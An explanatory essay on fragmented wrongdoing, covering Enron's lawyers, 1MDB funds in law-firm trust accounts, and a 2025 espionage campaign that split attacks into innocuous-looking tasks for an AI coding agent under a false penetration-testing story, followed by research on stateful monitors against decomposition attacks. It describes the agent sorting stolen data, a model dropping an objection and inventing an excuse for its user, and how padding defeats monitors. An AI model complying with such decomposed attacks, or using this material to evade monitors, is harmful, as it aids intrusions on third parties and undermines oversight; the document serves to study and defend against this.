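| James Derrick, general counsel | Running the legal department and advising the board |

According to Batson, Vinson & Elkins's fees from Enron were about $162 million over the five years, and Andrews & Kurth's were about $29 million.

According to the ABA Journal's report on the examiner's findings, Derrick saw himself mainly as an administrator and left transactions to the senior lawyer in each business unit. Few of the problems reached him. When the board considered letting Fastow run the first partnership, Derrick advised it on whether Enron's ethics code applied and whether the board could waive it, but apparently not on the risks. Rogers had to decide what to tell investors about the special purpose entities, and testified that he found them "complex".

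Enron's legal department, like the Bank of New England, had employees who between them knew the important facts. In August 2000 Stuart Zisman, an in-house lawyer, wrote to senior colleagues that most of the investments going into the Raptors were bad, and that this might lead someone to believe Enron was "cooking" its books. The in-house lawyers never took these concerns to the board. The following March, in-house lawyers looked for a way to put the extra 12 million shares into the Raptors without asking the board, and decided that an earlier general resolution allowed it. A director who had heard about both the bad investments and the extra shares would have had good reason to stop the transaction.

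There was another gap between the lawyers and Enron's accountants, Arthur Andersen. An accountant could treat a FAS 140 transaction as a sale only if Enron had given up control of the investment. A law firm's "true sale" opinion addresses whether it had. Vinson & Elkins sometimes gave a weaker "true issuance" opinion, which did not address this. Batson thought a jury could find that the firm knew of this limitation and knew that Andersen was relying on the opinions. Simon (2004), in *Wrongs of Ignorance and Ambiguity*, says the opinions were technically correct but did not support Enron's accounting.

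The law professor Robert Rasmussen told ABA Journal that such a gap can go unnoticed because the lawyers and the accountants each assume that the other group has approved the deal. Each group can cite a respected firm that seems to have checked the hard part.

Andrews & Kurth's position is harder to explain by the division of work. In December 1999 it asked Enron whether paying off the loan within two months, and so undoing the sale, would jeopardise the accounting. Batson found no evidence that Enron answered. In May 2001 the firm commented on an Enron memo about these transactions. According to the memo, Enron always planned to unwind them by repaying the loan, but the deal documents could not mention the plan because of the accounting and the legal opinions. Andrews & Kurth had worked on 28 of these deals and helped to reverse 15, whereas a firm that had worked on only one would have seen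 a client change its mind about a sale.

### The figure that Fastow kept to himself

Enron had to describe its dealings with Fastow's partnerships in the proxy statement it sent shareholders in 2001. That January, Jordan Mintz, the finance unit's senior lawyer, wrote to Rogers and a partner at Vinson & Elkins about how to handle Fastow's earnings. Fastow believed that Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, would shut the partnerships down if he knew how much Fastow had made on a single deal. Mintz thought the lawyers should be "creative" to avoid a stark disclosure. Vinson & Elkins then advised on leaving out the amount, although the firm did not know what it was.

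Some lawyers did ask Fastow for the figure. Representative John Dingell told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that when Fastow refused to give it, they decided to deal with it the next year. The disclosure rule called for the amount "where practicable", so not having it may have made it easier to omit. These lawyers had much more reason to be suspicious than most gatekeepers in a divided scheme, because they knew that the figure existed, that Fastow was hiding it from his superiors, and why.

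Simon calls this kind of behaviour deliberate ignorance, meaning that people avoid learning something because knowing it would make them responsible. He pairs it with calculated ambiguity, or speaking so vaguely that a listener takes the hint but the speaker can later deny giving one. His example from Enron's collapse is an e-mail that a lawyer at Andersen sent in October 2001, when she knew an official investigation was likely. She suggested reminding the Enron team of the firm's policy on keeping documents. The ten-page policy contained instructions both to preserve documents and to destroy them. The team shredded a large quantity of documents. Simon thinks she may have meant to encourage this, but finds it equally plausible that she did not know what to advise and avoided committing herself.

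He traces both habits to a type of organisation he calls Ambivalent Bureaucracy, in which unwritten expectations compete with the written rules. Managers reward subordinates for results such as profits, let them choose the methods, and make it clear that they do not want bad news. A subordinate who breaks the law to meet a target has received no order to do so, and the manager can truthfully say he didn't know. This may be a strategy, since the law often requires proof of knowledge or intent, or it may be mere habit. Simon thinks habit better explains people who avoid knowledge even when doing so puts them at risk.

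If he is right, a scheme can become fragmented without an organiser to divide it, because everyone passes on as little as possible and eventually nobody may know the whole. Enron fits this description only partly, because Batson found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Fastow and several other finance officers knew the company's accounts were misleading.

### An inquiry that left the accounting to the accountants

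In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, wrote to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that she feared the company would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She asked for an investigation and warned him not to use Vinson & Elkins, because it had worked on some of the transactions. Derrick, who had practised at the firm for 20 years, hired it to investigate anyway.

The firm and Enron agreed on a preliminary review, in which the lawyers would not second-guess Andersen's accounting, analyse every transaction or search fully for evidence. They interviewed ten people, mostly senior staff at Enron and Andersen, many of whom had a personal stake in the outcome. *Enron*, a set of course readings (Baird and Picker, 2002), reprints the letter of 15 October 2001 in which the firm concluded that Enron did not need to investigate further.

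The next day Enron announced $1.01 billion in charges. It filed for bankruptcy less than seven weeks later.

Derrick told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that a new firm would have needed a long time to understand the transactions. There is some support for this, since the outside lawyers and accountants Enron brought in that October took several months to report. He added that hiring other accountants to check Andersen, then one of the most respected firms in the world, would have seemed extraordinary. But an outside accountant could probably have found out within a few weeks, without mastering every transaction, what backed the Raptors apart from Enron's own shares.

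Dilg denied that his firm had a conflict of interest, saying that Watkins had questioned the accounting and Fastow's role, not the quality of the legal work. He also pointed out that the letter warned of the Raptors' credit problems, aggressive accounting, conflicts of interest and the risk of lawsuits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron’s Law Firm Conducted Cursory Probe, Witness Says*, the partner who led the review later testified that it was not a whitewash. He accepted that his firm would not have counted as independent for a full investigation.

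Simon makes two objections to Vinson & Elkins's deference to Andersen. First, the accounting depended largely on whether Enron had kept control of the assets, which was partly a legal question that the firm had already advised on. Second, the firm understood the criticisms well enough to summarise them, but it did so under the heading "Bad Cosmetics" and treated them as a matter of appearances so long as the accountants were comfortable. The test in securities law is whether a reasonable investor would want to know a fact, and a fact that would look terrible in a newspaper will often meet it.

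The lawyers deferred to the board in much the same way. Directors had approved Fastow's partnerships on condition that board committees reviewed the transactions every year. Vinson & Elkins checked documents to see whether the reviews had taken place, but did not interview the directors about what they had reviewed. A later inquiry for the board, led by the law school dean William Powers, found that the reviews had been brief and that the directors had greatly overestimated how much others were checking. Simon wonders whether the lawyers, or Lay, preferred not to find this out, but he offers no direct evidence.

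They also did not look outside the company. Jeffrey McMahon, a senior finance officer, told them that some bankers believed they had to invest in Fastow's partnership to get other business from Enron. The lawyers asked Fastow, who denied it, but they did not ask any bankers. Three days after the lawyers sent their letter, McMahon gave them the names of banks that had complained.

The Powers inquiry found the worst problems in the Raptors only after studying the transactions in detail and discussing them with its own accountants. Vinson & Elkins had agreed to conduct its review without doing either. The Los Angeles Times' *Vinson & Elkins’ Turn in the Enron Spotlight* reports that the subcommittee's chairman wondered whether the firm had been unable to discover these problems, unwilling to, or not directed to. The terms of the review are enough to explain most of the failure, whatever the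 firm's motives were.

### Whether too many lawyers were the problem

In a 2006 article, the lawyers Norman Veasey and Christine Di Guglielmo warned companies about what they called compartmentalisation, or splitting legal work among many lawyers and firms. A team handling one piece of a complicated deal may not know enough about the rest to recognise a problem or tell the right person about it. Law Department Management Blog's *Compartmentalized legal work raises legal risks* quotes the warning and suggests off-the-books financing as an example.

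Their warning fits Derrick's department well but the outside firms less well, because Enron repeatedly gave its most questionable work to the same few advisers. A 2,000-page congressional report on Enron's taxes, described in The Lawyer's *Congress slams Enron advisers over tax*, found that the company chose from "the same small pool of outside advisers" for many transactions. An adviser from the pool who was not working for Enron on a deal sometimes worked for the other side. Someone trying to keep lawyers ignorant would use a new firm for every deal.

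Batson attributed the lawyers' conduct less to ignorance than to how they saw their role. He thought some had forgotten that their client was the company, not the officers who instructed them. Others seemed to see themselves as implementers who documented a decision or answered a narrow question. A lawyer who takes that view can know about most of a scheme and still treat everything outside the assignment as someone else's responsibility. Dilg came close to defending this view at the hearing. He said lawyers could properly advise on a transaction if it was legal and the right managers had approved it, without approving either the business decision or the accounting. Dingell had said in his opening statement, before any of the lawyers testified, that until Enron he had always thought of lawyers as more than highly paid technicians.

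All of the firms and lawyers denied wrongdoing, and Batson did not conclude that any of them had committed malpractice. He asked only whether there was enough evidence for a court to send a claim to a jury, even if other evidence contradicted the claim. Vinson & Elkins's lawyer stressed this to ABA Journal, and Andrews & Kurth's lawyer called the criticisms unfounded. The lawyers could also argue that the board had approved many of the transactions.

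Batson and about 100 colleagues spent 18 months reconstructing Enron's divided scheme, gathering more than 40 million pages of documents and the testimony of about 300 witnesses. They charged about $75 million, plus $20 million in expenses. No law firm could investigate on this scale before accepting a piece of work, but some of the most revealing evidence was in short memos and e-mails that Enron's lawyers had written or received at the time.

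### 1MDB money in law firms' accounts

A law firm may know far less when its main contribution is to receive money and pay it out again. The American government alleges that this happened with money from 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB), an investment fund that the Malaysian state set up in 2009. According to the US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2017), officials and their associates diverted billions of dollars from the fund between 2009 and 2014, in four phases:

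| Phase | Supposed purpose | Amount allegedly diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | A joint venture with a Saudi oil company | More than $1 billion |
| 2012 | Investments paid for by two bond issues | About $1.37 billion |
| 2013 | A joint venture with an Abu Dhabi fund | More than $1.26 billion |
| 2014 | Buying back options from the Abu Dhabi side | More than $850 million |

In the first phase, the money went to a Swiss account in the name of a company called Good Star. 1MDB officials allegedly told banks that Good Star belonged to the Saudi company or the joint venture. According to the complaint, its real owner was Low Taek Jho, a Malaysian financier who had no formal position at 1MDB but had considerable control over it. Low allegedly moved more than $400 million through that account into the United States.

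Some of the fund's money reached the United States through law firms. ABA Journal's *BigLaw firms say protocols followed after US claims two trust accounts held* reports the government's claims that Shearman & Sterling received $368 million in 11 wire transfers over about a year and that DLA Piper held $218 million for 13 days. The government did not accuse either firm of wrongdoing, and according to South China Morning Post's *1MDB probe*, it did not claim that Shearman or its lawyers knew or suspected that the money was stolen.

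Lawyers commonly keep their clients' money in a pooled account, called a trust or client account. The bank has one customer, the law firm, and sees one balance. The firm keeps its own ledger of how much belongs to each client. If a client is buying a hotel with money from a company abroad, the money comes into the pooled account and the firm sends it to the seller when the sale closes. The firm's bank sees the two payments, some days apart, but may need the firm's ledger to connect them. The seller's bank sees a payment from a well-known law firm.

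The law firm's bank is in much the same position as a correspondent bank in the Russian Laundromat. The firm itself knows its client and the purchase, but it doesn't see how the money reached the account the client pays from. In the 1MDB case, the firm didn't see the bond issues, the false joint venture or the earlier transfers.

Shearman said that its account was not used to hide anything, that the account documents named its clients, and that it had also opened other accounts in their names. If so, the bank could have learned from the documents whom the firm was acting for, but not where the clients got the money.

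The firm also said that it had followed its anti-money-laundering procedures, had no reason to think the money was illegal, and was doing what law firms commonly do when clients buy property. That fairly describes buying a hotel, but prosecutors also say that Low and his friends used Shearman accounts to pay for casino trips, yacht and jet rentals and an interior decorator. A client can pay such bills from an ordinary bank account, so if the allegation is right, the firm could have asked why this client wanted a law firm to pay them, even without knowing anything about Malaysia.

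The amounts were unusual too. New York law reserves this type of pooled account for sums too small, or held too briefly, to earn enough interest to justify a separate account. Even at 0.1% annual interest, $218 million earns about $7,800 in 13 days, which would probably cover the cost of opening a separate account. Somebody at the firm therefore had an ordinary reason to examine the payment more closely, although its size does not in itself suggest money laundering, because the rule exists to decide who gets the interest.

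### How much a lawyer must ask

When the 1MDB allegations became public in 2016, American law required banks, but not lawyers, to ask customers about the source of their money and to report suspicious activity. The ABA had published voluntary guidance in 2010 that encouraged lawyers to look into each client's circumstances and money. The lawyer Bruce Zagaris told the South China Morning Post that the guidance was "a joke" because ignoring it had no consequences.

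In August 2023 the ABA amended its model rules to require lawyers to inquire into and assess the facts of each representation before accepting it, and to keep doing so as the work goes on. Under the official comment, the depth of the inquiry depends on the risk. Lawyers should consider, among other things, who ultimately owns a client company, which countries are involved, and who pays money into the client account or receives money from it.

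The ABA's Formal Opinion 513, of August 2024, explains how much checking a lawyer must do. A long-standing client with a routine matter may need very little, while an unknown foreign company buying property may need a lot. The lawyer does not have to resolve every doubt, but may go ahead only after concluding that the work is unlikely to assist a crime or fraud. Like the ABA's other model rules, the change binds lawyers only where a state adopts it, and it does not require them to report anything to the government.

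European lawyers have been subject to money-laundering law for much longer. EU directives apply to them when they help clients buy property or businesses, manage money, open accounts or set up companies. They must identify the client and the people who really own it, monitor the relationship, and report suspicions. They generally don't have to report information they receive while advising on a client's legal position or handling litigation. Each country currently applies these duties through its own legislation, but from July 2027 an EU regulation will apply most of them directly.

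The UK has similar rules and backs them with a criminal offence. A lawyer doing this kind of work can go to prison for failing to report money laundering that he suspected, or had reasonable grounds to suspect, unless the information came to him in privileged circumstances. The "reasonable grounds" test matters a great deal in a divided scheme because it covers a lawyer who suspected nothing but should have, whereas the American test for wilful blindness requires that the lawyer himself believed the crime was highly probable.

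Many lawyers object that a duty to report turns them into informers against their own clients. Courts have disagreed about how serious this is. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights upheld France's version of the duty, partly because it exempted lawyers' work defending clients and sent reports through the head of the local bar instead of straight to the authorities. In 2015 Canada's Supreme Court struck down federal money-laundering rules as they applied to lawyers, even though the rules did not require lawyers to report suspicious transactions. The court objected to the powers to search law offices and to the requirement that lawyers keep more records than they needed to serve their clients. The ABA has argued that supervision by state courts and the threat of prosecution are enough.

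Another objection is that checking where money came from burdens honest clients. Someone buying a modest house may have to show a solicitor the source of the deposit after showing the bank much the same papers. A small firm also has to pay for these checks out of much smaller fees than Shearman's.

For a purchase like those in the 1MDB case, the European rules would have required a law firm to ask questions that American law left to its discretion. The firm might have received false answers, as the banks allegedly did from 1MDB officials, but a false answer about $368 million usually requires supporting documents that someone can check. The same rules would have done less in Enron's case, because everyone knew who the client was and it was one of the most admired companies in America.

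A duty to assess the facts would have been more useful there. In December 1999, Andrews & Kurth rightly asked whether Enron could undo a sale within two months and still call it a sale. There is no sign that the firm received an answer, and it kept working on these transactions until October 2001.

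## An espionage campaign divided into small tasks for an AI agent, 2025

An AI agent can question its user, as Andrews & Kurth questioned Enron, but it has little way of telling whether the answer is true. In 2025 a group of hackers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, small tasks from an espionage campaign and lied about their purpose.

The AI agent could question or refuse the attackers' requests within a conversation, and Anthropic, its provider, could compare conversations, close accounts and warn victims.

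### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, but the opening of CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that 30 or more organisations were breached.

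Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers. The targets also matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had other evidence he could not disclose. China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking.

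Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, such as whether to start exploiting the weaknesses the agent had found. They also had to check the agent's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret.

The estimate probably leaves out the work of building the software that directed the agent, which Klein called the hardest part of the operation. He thought the attacks would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

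### What one session showed the agent

The hackers' software divided each attack into small technical tasks for separate sessions of the agent. It also tracked progress and combined the results, which the organisers in earlier cases had to do themselves. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own.

In a given session, the user might have asked the agent to survey a network or check whether a password worked. The user claimed to work for a cybersecurity firm testing a client's defences. Companies do hire such firms to try to break into their systems, and an honest tester makes much the same requests.

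Dividing the work hid the rest of the attack from the agent, but it could not hide that the agent was probing somebody's computers. The hackers needed the false story to explain the probing. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting the agent to take part.

Some sessions must have revealed more than a fragment of the scheme. Anthropic also says that the agent kept its working context over several days, sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence, and wrote up the progress of the attacks. A company that hires a security tester wants to know whether an intruder could reach its data, and has no obvious need for the tester to take the data and rank it by intelligence value.

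This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the agent worked without the wider malicious context. The statement is probably true of sessions that did one narrow task, but much less so of those that coordinated or summarised the work. In those sessions, the agent wrongly accepted the story it was given. Anthropic did not publish the conversations, so outsiders cannot tell how many sessions of each kind there were or how often the agent objected.

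### What the provider saw across sessions

Anthropic had much better evidence than any single narrow session provided. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is far faster than people could work. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day after publication.) The agent also took in far more data than it wrote out as text, a sign that it was going through stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. The same operation ran against several organisations at once.

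An honest testing firm could produce some of these signs, since it may have many clients and automate its work. Ordinary programming agents also send requests quickly. The signs therefore justified an investigation more than an immediate ban.

Anthropic detected the attack in mid-September 2025, and says it eventually did so because the attack was sustained. It has not published the campaign's start date, so the delay before detection is unknown. Over the ten days after detection, its investigators mapped the campaign and banned accounts as they identified them.

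Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, say that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. They use the case to show why a monitor that reads one conversation at a time can miss a divided attack. Anthropic's account suggests that sustained activity triggered the alarm and that the company did most of the linking afterwards. If so, the attackers' speed helped to expose them, and the same alarm would be less useful against a slower campaign.

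Anthropic notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, informed the authorities and shared information with other companies. It improved its classifiers, which sort traffic by likely misuse, to recognise this kind of attack. It also began testing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier and developing methods for investigating operations spread over many sessions or accounts. The investigators had made considerable use of Claude to analyse the data during the ten days.

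### Evidence that outsiders could not check

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers, that other organisations can use to recognise the same attacker. He also said the techniques were ordinary and defenders could already detect them. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without indicators, other organisations could not tell whether they had been victims too.

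Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. This helped those organisations, but a chemical company without such an agreement would have had to rely on Anthropic, or someone else with the indicators, to identify it as a victim and tell it.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign. But she said the public still did not know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable the agent's work was. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have built their own. She suggested they might have wanted the publicity, as a message to Washington. They may also have wanted a better agent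 than they had at home.

For a study of divided schemes, whether the individual tasks looked innocent matters more than how much of the work humans did. Anthropic is the only public source for the claim that the tasks looked innocent, and it has a reason to stress this because its product helped to attack thirty organisations. Independent evidence exists for the method, though not for this campaign. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, a security research group, reported from logs left on attackers' own computers that criminals were getting past AI safeguards by splitting risky work across sessions and files.

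### What a law-abiding agent would have known

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should be designed to refuse illegal actions. They borrow a principle from the law on human agents, such as employees, who have a duty to obey only lawful instructions. An agent built this way would refuse to break into a chemical company for a foreign government if it understood what it was doing, but it might not understand if the break-in were divided into small tasks.

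Many crimes require knowledge or intent, and people dispute whether an AI system can have either. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to handle this but don't choose one. A court might treat an AI as knowing any information someone gave it while it was working. Or the court might ask whether a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harm.

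Under either approach, an agent that sees one harmless-looking task and a plausible explanation has probably done nothing wrong, because it is judged by what the organiser chose to show it.

The reasonable-person test is more demanding when the agent is an expert. Claude was skilled enough to find weaknesses in corporate systems, so the fair comparison is with a security professional. A professional would know that a genuine test normally has a written agreement naming the systems and setting limits, and would want to see it before attacking anything. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report an argument that AI should be held to a still higher standard because it can and should outperform people at many tasks. Even under a superhuman standard of care, an agent could not take account of a session it could not see.

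Much also depends on whether "an AI" means a single session of Claude or every session running at the time. The second reading would bring back the collective-knowledge doctrine and apply it to copies of a model that shared no memory except what the hackers' software passed between them.

### What the agent could have asked

The agent could reasonably have asked who owned the systems, who had authorised the test, which systems were off limits, and what would happen to any data it found. The hackers already had a cover story and could have made up the rest. An attacker is nearly as likely as an honest tester to give good answers, so the agent would have learned very little from them.

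A user's bad answer can give an AI model more reason for suspicion. Talos describes a man who was using a model to run a huge bulk-email operation. When the model objected that the recipients had never signed up for his service, he said they were his own former users. The address lists carried the names of other businesses, but the model withdrew its objection and even invented an innocent explanation for the names. The lists alone gave it enough reason to doubt him.

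The agent in the 2025 campaign had a similar opportunity when it was sorting stolen data. It could have asked why a defensive test required this, and stopped if the answer made no sense.

A provider can sometimes detect a convincing lie by comparing claims across accounts. The users of several accounts might say they work for the same testing firm, or produce the same letter of authorisation for unrelated clients, even though each claim is believable on its own. The provider could also ask the supposed client, much as Singer Hutner could have asked Rockwell about its leases. A target that had never ordered a test would have said so, immediately exposing the hackers' story.

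A provider could not sensibly do this for every request. Companies often keep security tests secret, sometimes from their own technical staff, and a tester may have promised not to name the client.

Demanding proof from the user would also turn away many honest people. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 users who ask for this sort of help is an attacker, that 90% of honest users can prove they have permission, and that 5% of attackers can fake the proof. Among 100,000 users there would be 100 attackers and 99,900 honest people:

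| | Can show proof | Cannot show proof |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 5 | 95 |
| Honest users | 89,910 | 9,990 |

An agent that refused everyone without proof would stop 95 attackers and turn away 9,990 honest users, or about 105 for each attacker stopped. Some of those users would be students, or people testing their own equipment who have no paperwork to show.

That burden is probably too heavy for a request to explain a known weakness, but it seems more reasonable for an attempt to break into someone else's live system. The hackers' software paused for human approval before such steps. An agent could ask for evidence at the same points without questioning everyone who wants help with security.

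Refusals can also hurt the victims of attacks. In September 2026 Cisco Talos warned that safeguards were increasingly blocking legitimate defensive work. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was responding to a breach that July, the main cloud model it used refused to analyse the forensic data. A determined attacker may lose less from a refusal. Talos saw one attacker abandon a model that refused its requests and finish the job with an uncensored model.

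### The same method in other hands

By September 2026 the approach was no longer unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that the operating model of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated attacks instead of just giving advice. These findings largely answer the doubts raised in 2025 about whether agents could do so much, but they do not provide the evidence some critics wanted to see for that particular campaign.

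In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators both helped find them. The number of people or schemes behind the accounts could be much smaller. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous attackers now differed from the rest in how well they organised the work of AI systems, which it called orchestration, rather than in technical skill.

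An account may not belong to the person using it. In one case in the September report, criminals stole a company's API key, a code that identifies a paying customer to an AI service, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider that looked only at the account would have attributed their requests to the company. Blocking the key would stop the attackers, but also any legitimate work the company was doing with it.

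## Experiments with monitors that read one user's whole history

After Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign, its investigators spent ten days identifying the accounts involved. A stateful monitor does some of this work automatically as requests arrive, by keeping evidence from earlier requests and using it to judge each new one.

A divided scheme is easiest to detect when its parts are spread over time under one name, because they are already in one file. Even then, researchers have found it hard to catch most schemes without also flagging many innocent users.

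### How researchers score a monitor

Suppose 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 users are running a scheme, the same rate of 1 in 10,000 as in the earlier calculation. A monitor that flags 90 of the 100 has a recall of 90%. Its false-positive rate is the share of innocent users it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged users who are running a scheme.

| False-positive rate | Innocent users flagged | Schemes caught | Precision |
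|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |

Precision depends heavily on how rare schemes are. Many experiments use about as many harmful cases as innocent ones. In a test with 100 of each, the monitor in the first row would have a precision of 90%. On the provider's real users, more than 99.9% of the same monitor's flags would be wrong.

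Most monitors produce a score, and the provider sets the threshold at which someone acts. A lower threshold catches more schemes but also flags more innocent users. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on how rare schemes are, which makes it useful for research. But when schemes are rare, a monitor with an AUC of 0.95 may still flag too many innocent users to be practical.

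### Rereading the conversation after every request

The most direct approach is to reread the whole conversation each time the user makes a request. Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues tested this in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. Their dataset, DecomposedHarm, has 4,634 tasks, each with a divided version, and covers questions, image requests and jobs for AI agents.

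The best monitor was a small model with a carefully written prompt. It reached a defence rate of 93% and did better than the reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting the cost by 90% and the delay by half. The delay matters because the monitor has to finish its check before the agent acts.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) explains that the dataset marks the request at which the harmful goal comes within reach, and credits a monitor for flagging that request or any earlier one. A monitor that flags the second of seven requests on suspicion therefore scores as well as one that waits for real evidence. A defence rate also does not measure how many innocent users the monitor would stop.

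Mixing unrelated innocent requests into a divided task made the harm harder to recognise, but Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that their monitors remained robust. When a monitor rereads the whole conversation, early requests stay in its input however much padding follows, as long as the conversation is short enough for the model to read at once.

The drawback is that the monitor's work grows roughly with the square of the number of requests. After n requests of similar length, it has read 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 requests, counting repeats. That is 28 for a conversation with seven requests, but 80,200 for a user with 400.

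### Keeping the thirty most suspicious requests

A provider that wants to cover months of separate conversations needs a shorter record. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) first measured how well a filter worked on single requests. They used Llama Guard 3, a small model built to sort safe requests from unsafe ones, and gave it divided tasks and ordinary attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. They then trained it on a fifth of the examples.

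| AUC of the filter | Ordinary attempts | Divided tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| After training | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Before training, the filter was only slightly better than chance on divided tasks. Even after training on the same kind of attack, it rated a harmful request as less suspicious than an innocent one about a quarter of the time.

This was a hard test because the harmful and innocent requests covered similarly sensitive subjects. The harmful ones were parts of questions that leading models refuse, and the innocent ones were parts of questions that the models answer. Most real users ask about nothing of the kind, so their innocent requests should be easier to recognise. But a request counted as harmful because of the question it came from, and some of these requests may have been things any student could ask, which no filter could classify correctly from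 the request alone.

The researchers then judged users instead of individual requests. The simplest method is a rolling window, in which the monitor reads a user's most recent requests, assumed to be about 30. This method works if the harmful requests come close together. If 30 innocent requests follow a harmful one, the monitor reads only the innocent ones.

Their alternative was a buffer for each user. The trained filter scores every request, and the buffer keeps the 30 with the highest scores, however old they are. A second model reads those 30 together and classifies the user as harmful or not. The researchers tested it on users with 10 to 400 past requests. If the second model reads the buffer after each of 400 requests, it reads at most 12,000 requests in total, counting repeats, compared with 80,200 for a monitor that rereads the whole history each time.

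Judging the 30 requests in the buffer together, instead of one at a time, raised Llama Guard's AUC from 0.76 to 0.79. It raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B, a general model about nine times as large, from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model probably gained much more because it was better at working out what the requests had in common.

### Why padding still causes false alarms

The buffer works only if harmful requests look more suspicious, on average, than innocent ones. Brown and colleagues state this assumption, but their figures suggest it can be weak. Suppose a user makes one harmful request and 399 innocent ones, and the filter has an AUC of 0.76. On average, 24% of the innocent requests, or about 96, will score higher than the harmful one, so the harmful request will often fail to get one of the buffer's 30 places.

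A provider can make up for this by acting on weaker evidence, but it will then flag more innocent people. Brown and colleagues found that padding could still raise false alarms considerably for every classifier they tried. Their figures for precision, with the threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful cases, give some idea of the problem:

| Share of requests that were harmful | Filter on single requests | Buffer |
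|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18% |

The buffer performed far better than the filter, though the comparison probably overstates its advantage, because the filter's figures seem to count requests while the buffer's count users. Even so, more than four in five of the buffer's flags were wrong. The paper calls this share a "false-positive rate", but it is one minus precision, so it does not mean that the buffer flagged more than 80% of innocent users.

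Ranking requests one at a time can also miss pairs that are suspicious only in combination, like the two purchases in the earlier example, because a buffer may discard both requests before the second model compares them.

### What newer agents notice unaided

These experiments used models that are now old, and a better agent might need less help from a monitor. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested seven agents, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 253 harmful tasks in simulated workplace software. They gave the agents each task first whole and then in parts, and cleared the conversation before each new part, as if it had come from a different account.

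Six of the agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were divided, the same six refused at least one part in only 5.5% to 16.6% of cases. They fully completed 42.7% to 68.3% of the divided tasks, compared with at most 2.8% of the whole ones. Their failures were mostly due to mistakes in using the software.

Three separate safety filters, shown the parts without their context, rated about 97% of them harmless. An agent that refused requests like these would also refuse a lot of ordinary office work, so it would be harsh to call agents careless for accepting them.

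Agents resist divided tasks somewhat better when they can see the earlier requests. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested nine models on the same divided tasks. On average, the attacker succeeded in 18.7% of attempts when all the parts were in one message, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session. Success meant obtaining at least half of what the harmful goal required. Results varied a lot between models, and for two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, dividing the task made no meaningful difference. The experiment covered only two kinds of harm, so it is a poor basis for ranking models.

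### Newer monitors

Better models have helped monitors more than agents that see one part at a time. Pramod and colleagues expanded the agent tasks in DecomposedHarm, 582 harmful and 583 innocent, into full conversations with simulated tools. They tested a monitor that runs on Google's open model Gemma 4 and rereads everything. It had an AUC of 0.96 and caught 95.6% of the harmful tasks while flagging no more than 10% of the innocent ones.

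Memory accounts for only part of the improvement since 2025. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.60 for the untrained filter that Brown and colleagues tested. Newer models may be more accurate, and an agent's actions probably reveal more than a user's question does. The innocent cases may also have been easier to classify.

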